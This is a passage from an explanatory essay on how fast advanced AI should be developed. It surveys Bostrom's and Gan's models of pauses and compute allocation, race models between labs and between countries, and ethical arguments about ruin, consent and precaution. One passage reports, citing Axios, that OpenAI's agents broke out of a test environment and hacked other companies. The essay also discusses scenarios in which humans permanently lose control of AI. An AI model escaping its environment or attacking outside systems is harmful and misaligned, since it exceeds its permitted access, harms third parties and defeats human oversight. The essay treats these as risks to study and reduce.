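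Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. As he acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse, which would lower all of these figures. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the technology is safer. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extends the model to include safety progress during a pause. Correcting a coding error in August 2025 revealed cases in which some pause is the best choice.

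### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes a far larger gain in life expectancy. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If advanced AI could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching such an AI immediately, with extinction risk *p*, would then increase life expectancy as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *p* below 97 percent.

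That figure compares launching now with never launching, and it depends heavily on how many years AI adds to people's lives and how much people discount the future. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the remaining 40 years of life expectancy are worth about 18 years and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the limit falls to about 44 percent.

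Waiting may be better than either choice if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. The table gives the delays Bostrom finds best, first with no discounting and then with a 3 percent discount rate.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None / none | None / none | None / never launch | None / never launch |
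| 10% | None / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7 / 7.5 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |

Slow safety progress can justify a longer delay than fast safety progress, because fast progress makes AI safe enough sooner. If safety isn't improving, delay has no benefit.

A policy that responds to evidence is better than a fixed delay. When Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to a more detailed version of the model, the best policy is to launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In one scenario, this policy lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Both are improvements by Bostrom's measure, but only if decision-makers act on the test results.

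The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people do. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually mean launching sooner. Whether people who want to take the risk may impose it on those who don't is a separate ethical question.

### Who counts

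Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people already alive. He reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he also counted everyone who might live in the future. He now summarises the earlier result as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. For example, if a good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable, a one-year delay loses a billionth of its value. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of that value, as much as a 10-million-year delay would lose.

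A simple rule shows how much of the disagreement comes from who counts. Let *P* be the current risk from launching AI, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m* the rate at which waiting destroys what people hope to gain. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

*rP* > *m*(1 − *P*).

The left side is the reduction in AI risk. The right side is the loss from waiting, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + *r*). This rule leaves out discounting and the small value of the years before launch, but it closely matches Bostrom's undiscounted results.

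If only existing people count, *m* is their death rate. Bostrom sets it at 1 in 40 a year, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But the 170,000 deaths a day he cites amount to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of roughly eight billion people. His constant rate is right on average over people's lifetimes but about three times too high for the next few years, since most people alive today are not old. It therefore overstates how many of them would die during a short delay.

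If everyone who might ever live counts, individual deaths during the delay hardly affect the total. The main danger in waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before AI arrives. The last row of the table below assumes, for illustration, a 0.1 percent chance of this each year. Each cell gives the AI risk at which society should stop waiting and launch.

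| Who counts, and what waiting costs | AI risk falls 1% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year | AI risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, 2.5% dying each year | 71% | 19% | 3.5% |
| People alive now, 0.8% dying each year | 44% | 7% | 1.1% |
| All future people, 0.1% yearly extinction risk from other causes | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

If AI risk falls by a tenth each year, counting future people lowers the acceptable risk to about one-twentieth of its level under Bostrom's assumptions. Correcting the near-term death rate accounts for a good part of the difference, even if future people are given no weight. At an initial risk of 20 percent, the corrected rate would justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

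*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the same two dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. It would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even larger risks, which fits the pattern in the table.

In a reply to critics, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that only existing people matter, or endorse that view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. His 97 percent figure is therefore not a recommendation, but it does show that someone who cares only about existing people can't reject advanced AI just because it carries a substantial chance of extinction. They would also have to doubt that AI would extend lives as much as he assumes, or expect delay to make it safer.

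### When faster progress is safer

The last row of the table covers the case where waiting is itself dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* and argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of extinction, even if it raises the yearly risk for a while.

Faster progress can reduce total risk because a society spends less time at each dangerous stage of technology. Suppose a society faces a 1 percent yearly risk until it develops better defences, and developing them carries a one-off risk of 5 percent. If this takes 20 years, the total risk is about 22 percent. If it takes 10 years, the total is about 14 percent. In this case, speed improves safety and brings the benefits forward, so there is no trade-off. But if hurrying raised the one-off risk from 5 to 15 percent, the faster path would be slightly more dangerous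 than the slower one.

The other reason is that richer people will give up more for safety. In Jones's model with risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from six years' consumption to thirteen. A society twice as rich should therefore be willing to give up a much larger share of its consumption for the same reduction in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the result an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls as society pays for protection, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

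This argument has three important conditions:

- The acceleration has to be "sector-neutral", which means that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. A rush to build more capable AI while safety research continues at its old pace doesn't qualify.
- Policy has to turn wealth into safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, objects that countries may keep spending on dangerous technology for fear of falling behind, however rich they become.
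- The acceleration itself must not add too much risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that only sufficiently extreme policy failures or direct contributions to risk would cancel the benefits.

In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces total risk. Above it, people again have to choose between consumption and safety. This is a good argument against assuming that a halt is safe, but it doesn't establish that AI companies are currently moving too slowly. Establishing that would require knowing the risk-minimising rate and whether safety research is keeping up.

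### Whether extra time becomes safety

Bostrom, in his analysis of delays, and those who call for a slower pace both assume that researchers will use extra time to make AI safer. The economist Li Gan (not Gans, who models learning by doing) examines this assumption in two 2026 papers.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the danger into two parts. "State hazard" accumulates for as long as people operate a model of a given capability. "Step hazard" comes from each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months of state hazard but doesn't remove any of the steps. A pause therefore reduces total risk only if

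(later danger removed by each month of research) × (danger still ahead) > (danger from one more month with the current model).

Gan takes his main scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI progresses in 18 months from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every cognitive task, with a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75 percent corresponds to *H* = 1.386. In his model, each month of safety research reduces all later hazard by about 8.3 percent.

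At the start, the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so an extra month of research lowers *H* by about 0.119 and adds only 0.002 in exposure. By about month 16, an extra month does more harm than good, because the current model is very dangerous and little danger remains for new research to prevent.

Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, matching a figure from the AI Futures Project. He then uses the model to estimate how much the lab's use of the pause matters. If the lab also moves the computing power (compute) it had been using to improve capabilities into safety research during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. If it uses all its compute to serve customers instead, it learns about safety at half the usual rate.

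Delay can even increase the danger. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute stretches the 18 months to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An early pause can still lower the risk by 4.7 points in that case, because the lab gains compute while it waits and then passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. This holds only if faster steps are no more dangerous than slow ones. If they are more dangerous, the stored-up compute could make the pause harmful. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, along with rules that create paperwork without reducing risk and a shift of AI work to less careful countries or the military.

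Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly danger and a limit on delay. Without new safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the lab's compute goes to safety, so they need at least 17 months. A one-year limit on delay gives them 30 months, but the lab also has to develop the model in that time. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can satisfy both limits.

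One schedule satisfies both if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes, though nobody has measured how productive it is. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety, then develops the model with an eighth of its compute and keeps using the rest for safety. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months.

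A developer can also improve safety by giving up something other than time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a lab that initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. Moving compute from customers to safety does not change when any capability arrives. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

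However, it is better to take compute for safety from capability research than from customers if customers would gain little from reaching the final model sooner. In the baseline, this holds if they would get less than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute afterwards. A lab that already spends most of its compute on research has another reason to take it from there, because cutting a large research budget by a small amount causes little delay. Gan cites one leading lab's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the better source of compute for safety.

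When customers do pay, most of the spending should come early, for much the same reason that an early pause is usually better than a late one. In the growth models, by contrast, society spends more on safety as it gets richer. The difference arises partly because Gan assumes the danger ends once the final model exists.

The 75 percent figure is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. In his model, lowering all the hazards by the same factor doesn't change whether a pause reduces risk, because the danger ahead and the danger of waiting shrink by the same proportion. It does change whether the reduction is worth the delay, but Gan doesn't try to settle that question, since he never converts lost services into risk.

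Bostrom's death figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose that only existing people count and that a successful AI would immediately end all deaths, so a one-year delay means 62 million more deaths. If the risk at full speed is 5 percent, Gan's 12-month pause lowers it to about 1.9 percent, which saves about 250 million lives in expectation. The pause saves more lives than it loses as long as the risk at full speed is above about 1.2 percent, or about 2 percent if safety research is only half as productive. If the research achieves nothing and the pause only prolongs exposure, no level of initial risk justifies it.

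## Models of competition and whether a developer can afford to be careful

Most of the models above have one decision-maker who sets the pace for everybody. But several companies and at least two countries are building advanced AI, and each has to consider what the others will do. If only one developer takes precautions, it may lose to one that doesn't, so all of them can end up taking a risk that none of them wants.

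### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the value the team loses when a rival succeeds instead.

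Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

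The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least *e*.

A lead of 0.1 offsets a tenth of the progress a team would lose by taking full precautions. With that lead and an *e* of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the teams mind losing less, so that *e* is 0.2, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. Doubling the lead reduces the risk as much as halving *e* does.

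Both teams would be better off if they could bind themselves to full precautions. With *e* at 0.5, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.2, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.1. But without a binding agreement, the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.9 and win, for a payoff of almost 0.9. The leader would then have to cut its own safety to get back in front, and the cuts would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.2. This can happen even if neither team is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

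### The number of teams and what they know

For larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A higher *μ* makes the race safer, because differences in capability matter more than the speed gained by skipping precautions. The table applies their formulas to a case where *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, which means a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

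| What teams know about capabilities | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger. When capabilities are public, the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams racing alone, so the winner has a smaller lead to give up for safety. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

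Knowledge of capabilities also tends to increase the danger, since a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut precautions. This is better evidence against publicising how close the race is than against letting outsiders inspect AI companies. Teams in the model cannot make agreements, and to keep one they would need to check each other's precautions. In practice, though, inspectors may find it hard to reveal a company's precautions without also revealing how close the race is.

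The model assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, that each team chooses once, and that no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless winner. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which isn't true of a developer that could rearrange its testing schedule. Because the inputs are invented, the 80 percent figure shows how strong the pressure can be but doesn't measure its actual strength.

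### What one lab's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds competition to the 18-month scenario from his other papers, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a head start improves a lab's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three.

If the labs moved together, one more month of delay would reduce their future payoff by only 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate, so they should accept it if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least that much. A lab that delays alone also loses ground in the contest, which raises the loss to 2.75 percent. Because it bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates, the delay must lower cumulative hazard by three times that figure, or about 8.3 percent, before the lab will accept it.

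| How the three labs behave | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They race | 18 | 75% |
| They follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger its research adds | 37 | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 | 12% |
| They follow the common rule that is best for them jointly | 69 | 6% |

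Gan set the value of a head start so that the labs would choose the speed he had already assumed, rather than measuring it, so the model can explain a race but is no evidence that one is happening. The head start also matters less if the full-speed risk is lower. His formula implies that below a risk of about 12 percent, labs would move at least as fast as he assumes even if a head start were worth nothing, because they are impatient and most of the harm falls on others. A shared rule still helps at lower risks. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the shared rule that is best for the labs lowers it to 3.8 percent.

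If only one lab cuts its capability research from 50 percent of its compute to almost nothing, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs made the same cut. An 18-point reduction is still large, and it contradicts the claim that a lab acting alone makes no difference.

Under Gan's payoffs, a surviving lab keeps a business worth 1, and one of the three labs wins a prize worth 3. A lab that cuts capability research to 10 percent of its compute finishes about ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning falls from 33 to about 19 percent. But the chance of catastrophe also falls, to 68 percent, so the lab's expected payoff is only about 2 percent lower. Cutting capability research to almost nothing would lower its expected payoff by about a fifth, but if all three labs did so, each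 lab's expected payoff would more than triple.

In this model, a developer can afford to be moderately careful as long as it believes in the danger. A lab that ignored the danger would see the same cut to 10 percent as a loss of nearly a quarter, which is a problem for cautious managers whose investors think the risk is negligible. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough.

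Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit speed. In the model, if audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Part of the benefit would be lost because safer development makes speed more attractive, so the labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common limit on speed, the same safety spending would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

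Publishing research could also stop the race in Gan's model. If every lab had to release its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead. Each lab's research would make every lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would take into account the full hazard its research created. In practice, however, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

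### The calls for a slower pace

People inside the industry describe their position much as these models do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies, chief executive Sam Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In a blueprint for federal rules, OpenAI argues that no single company should decide the pace.

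In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei went further in his September essay, calling for slower improvement now.

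The argument for preparing early is that a slowdown may become urgent before anybody can organise one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello.

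A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways for the US government to act before any international agreement:

- Temporarily stop work on more capable models, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Reserve about 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of that safety research, so they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work.
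- Allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- Have independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and cap it at, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best of these if a government can run it well. But companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use the assessments against a firm it disliked. Compute limits are cruder but easier to check. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, but its members disagree about whether it should begin today. Their median forecasts for full automation of coding range from 2027 to 2030.

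Some critics doubt the case for slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but consider other parts of the letter's argument less clear. They therefore recommend policies that would be useful whether or not a slowdown is necessary. If the danger is as small as Jensen Huang believes, the models still describe a race, but stopping it would have little benefit.

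### Whether slowing down would let China win

Trump's concern about losing to China applies the logic of the two-team model to countries. Not everyone who wants the US to lead China opposes safety work. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the US should protect its advantage in compute, which would put it in the best position to engage China on safety. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic policy official, told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up.

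The objection also has little force against many existing safety proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the main US bills would require the largest companies to do things like disclose the rules their models are supposed to follow. Disclosure takes some effort but doesn't require a pause.

A deliberate slowdown is harder to defend. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from US models and methods.

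A simple example shows how both estimates can be true. Suppose China advances by 4.9 units a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from copying. A US lead of 29.4 units is then a six-month lead. If the US stops, China has less and less left to copy, so its progress slows towards 1 unit a month and it needs 12 months to catch up. If all 4.9 units came from its own research, it would need only six. How long the US can stop without losing its lead therefore depends on how much China copies as well as on the size of the lead, and nobody has measured the copying directly.

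*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimates to model a leading country and a follower. Its results therefore don't independently support those estimates, but they show what else a unilateral pause depends on. The table gives the chance of catastrophe anywhere in the world.

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
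| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and work on safety | 7% | 79% |

The first column assumes that the winner can make the loser's programme harmless, perhaps by intervening against it. Trump's view that winning would help with the risks is close to this assumption. If he is right, a leader with a 12-month lead has a strong reason to use it on safety before finishing. Otherwise, neither winning the race nor pausing alone provides much protection, and a leader that pauses for all 12 months has no lead when it restarts.

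How a country slows down also matters. In Gan's model, one version of the monthly risk cap lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that makes researchers use older models raises the global risk to 87 percent. Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Spreading the delay out, by allocating 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout development, lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

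This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, when safety researchers have better models and are more productive. Its proposal lets the US relax the risk cap if China speeds up, whereas Gan's cap is fixed. Still, the conflict suggests that the best rule for a country acting alone may be quite different from the best rule under an international agreement.

In these models, the China objection is weak against a short slowdown by a country with a real lead, but strong against a long one. The best common rule for US labs in Gan's paper on competition would take 69 months, but a foreign follower would overtake them after about 14. Even a short pause is risky if the lead is small or the rival is well equipped. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months.

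Export controls and better security can complement a slowdown by lengthening the time a follower needs to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends that time from 12 to about 15 months. The AI Futures Project also argues that US companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so a faster race might simply give China better models to steal.

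### What an agreement would need

A longer slowdown requires both countries to take part, and each has to expect to notice in time if the other cheats. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspections, a race is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets only 1. With a probability *q* of timely discovery, cheating doesn't pay if

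*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which holds when *q* is at least 32 percent. Inspections don't need to be nearly perfect to deter a government that reasons this way. They would still miss two-thirds of attempts by a government that cheated anyway, so a country worried about that would want better ones.

The agreement becomes harder to enforce as the pause goes on. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret programme launched later can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the frozen leader if it launched at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it launched a year later, and 5.7 months if it launched after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, and eventually the burden of inspections outweighs the agreement's benefits. The table shows when this happens in a planned 36-month pause.

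| Conditions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, the end of the period modelled |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

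The months are unreliable, because Gan chose the national payoffs and inspection costs for illustration. When he replaces the invented risks with those from his 75 percent scenario, the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even if the other country cheated, so its threat to restart isn't believable. In the 25 percent scenario, the agreement is only slightly better than racing, so it lasts only a few days at the original inspection cost. Even when an agreement can hold, two countries that expect each other to cheat will still race.

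The direction of these effects is more useful than the dates because it shows which terms to negotiate. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the US and China limit the power capacity of new data centres. In Gan's model, slower growth in compute would make an agreement last longer. That would matter a great deal for the AI Futures Project's larger plan, which includes a five-year pause and which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as delaying superintelligence until 2040.

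Reuters reported in September 2026 that the US and China had agreed to hold talks on AI. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends using such talks to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying restraint. That would be useful even if neither government wants a pause yet, because according to the models, each has good reason to refuse a pause it can't verify.

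## Ethical arguments for and against treating safety as non-negotiable

Each of the economic models above weighs safety against something else, such as money, years of life or a lead over rivals. Many moral philosophers think people shouldn't always weigh harms this way. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. People who call AI safety non-negotiable often have a similar limit in mind.

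Such a limit is harder to apply to AI because releasing a system usually creates only a chance of harm. According to Sven Ove Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral philosophers had until recently neglected risk and left it to decision theory. The four main arguments that safety should constrain speed appeal to ruin, consent, precaution and legitimacy.

### Ruin

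A good average result isn't enough to justify deploying an AI system that might cause a loss people couldn't recover from. The average is a good guide to a gamble that people can repeat many times, because gains in some rounds make up for losses in others, but after an unrecoverable loss there would be no later gains to make up for it.

Suppose a society gambles each year, with a 90 percent chance of doubling its wealth and a 10 percent chance of being destroyed. Each gamble multiplies its expected wealth by 1.8. After 20 years, its expected wealth is about 127,000 times the starting level, but it has only a 12 percent chance of still existing.

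The best objection is that this example counts wealth instead of what wealth is worth to people. With a risk aversion of 2 in Jones's simple calculation, doubling consumption justifies at most an 8 percent risk of extinction, so people would refuse even the first gamble. On this view, a special rule against ruin is unnecessary if ruin is given a large enough negative value. Treating ruin as infinitely bad would make it impossible to rank options by expected value, because every option, including delay, carries some chance of ruin.

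One reply is that maximising expected value rules out some reasonable kinds of caution. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second has half as many expected deaths, but it doesn't seem unreasonable to choose the first to avoid the larger disaster. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this attitude risk-avoidance, which means giving more attention to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. It argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than dislike of unknown probabilities.

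In the earlier two-year example, waiting is better than full deployment if the possible loss, *L*, exceeds 90. Risk-avoidance lowers this threshold considerably. Suppose a risk-avoiding planner squares the 0.9 probability of the better outcome, giving it a weight of 0.81 and the worse outcome a weight of 0.19. Full deployment is then worth 16.2 − 0.19*L* and waiting is worth 8.1, so waiting is better once *L* exceeds about 43. The planner's choice still depends on the size of the loss. The ruin argument therefore supports giving catastrophe extra weight when comparing it with the benefits of deployment, but not refusing to make the comparison.

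### Consent

A company that releases an AI system early gets the revenue, while people who never bought the system may suffer the harm. If people have a right not to be exposed to serious risk without their agreement, and most have not agreed to the risks of advanced AI, then it is wrong for the company to impose those risks, even if the total benefit is large.

Counting only expected deaths ignores how a risk is distributed. In another of Hansson's examples, a planner must expose either one person to a 90 percent chance of death or a hundred people to a 1 percent chance each. Minimising expected deaths means choosing the first option, with 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1, even though one person then bears all the danger. Smith, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, considers someone who gambles with another person's life and happens to do no harm. Others could rightly have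 used force to stop him, and might rightly punish him afterwards, so imposing the risk seems to wrong the victim in itself.

Bostrom's heart patient may accept a dangerous operation because he is risking only his own life. If the operation also endangered everyone else in the hospital, his consent wouldn't be enough to justify it.

The obvious objection to a right against having risks imposed on us is that it would paralyse ordinary life. Every car journey slightly raises the chance that a stranger dies, so if driving required everyone's consent, any resident could stop all traffic in a town. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions: a threshold of risk below which nobody's rights are violated, and a weaker right that people may override if they pay compensation. Both have serious practical problems, and the paper concludes that the objection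 seems fatal unless someone can specify the morally relevant threshold.

Asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position doesn't settle whether safety should be negotiable. Suppose a technology gives 99 percent of people a gain of 10 and everyone else a loss of 100. The economist John Harsanyi thought people would choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, so they would accept the technology for its average gain of 8.9. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, so they would refuse it.

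Hansson instead proposes a right against risk that others can override when the risk belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gets to drive. A diagnostic tool in a public hospital could meet this standard, because the patients who suffer from its mistakes also benefit from its successes, but a system that endangers everybody while enriching a few companies would not.

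Compensation can make some unequal exchanges fairer. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what society owes to people who suffer severe harm from risky but very beneficial activities. If an AI agent damaged a business's computers, for example, an insurance fund could compensate the business. But Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Ekeli similarly argues that it is normally wrong to threaten the resources that future generations, who can't consent, will need to meet their basic physical needs.

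These limits are much narrower than a ban on all risk because they cover only certain kinds of harm. Their defenders still have to say what chance of irreparable harm is low enough to accept.

Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it. A defender of consent can reply that failing to rescue someone is different from endangering them. Few people would say that a company violates a patient's rights by finishing its tests before selling a cure. This reply is weaker when a government bans the cure, because the government is then stopping others from rescuing the patient. Consent is therefore a better argument for developers to restrain themselves than for a government to impose a long ban.

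### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Under the precautionary principle in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration and European Union law, as Hansson explains, authorities may, and often should, act against a danger that scientists have good reason to suspect but haven't proved. This legal principle permits caution without putting safety above everything else, though people often take it to mean that nobody may use a technology until someone has proved it safe.

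The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a stronger rule in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). It tells decision-makers to choose the option whose worst realistic outcome is least bad, provided that:

- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

Applied to AI, the argument is that people should choose the slower path because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe, a catastrophe would be unacceptable, and life without faster AI progress would be tolerable.

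The claim that slower progress would be tolerable is the most doubtful of these. It is least plausible for old or sick people, but if advanced AI could lengthen lives as much as Bostrom assumes, even healthy young people would have a lot to gain. Applying Gardiner's rule to a whole society therefore requires deciding whose prospects count.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives different reasons for taking precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay when the costs of precaution come now and the benefits much later. It also distinguishes known risks from dangers whose probability nobody knows. The first two reasons correct mistakes in how people weigh costs and benefits, so they don't imply that people should stop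 weighing them. His *Paralyzing Principle* compares precaution to insurance, and whether insurance is worth buying depends partly on its price.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strongest precautionary principles because they put the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk, and every available step creates one. Taken literally, they end up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". His examples include drug regulation, where a delay may protect patients from side effects but leave others to die untreated.

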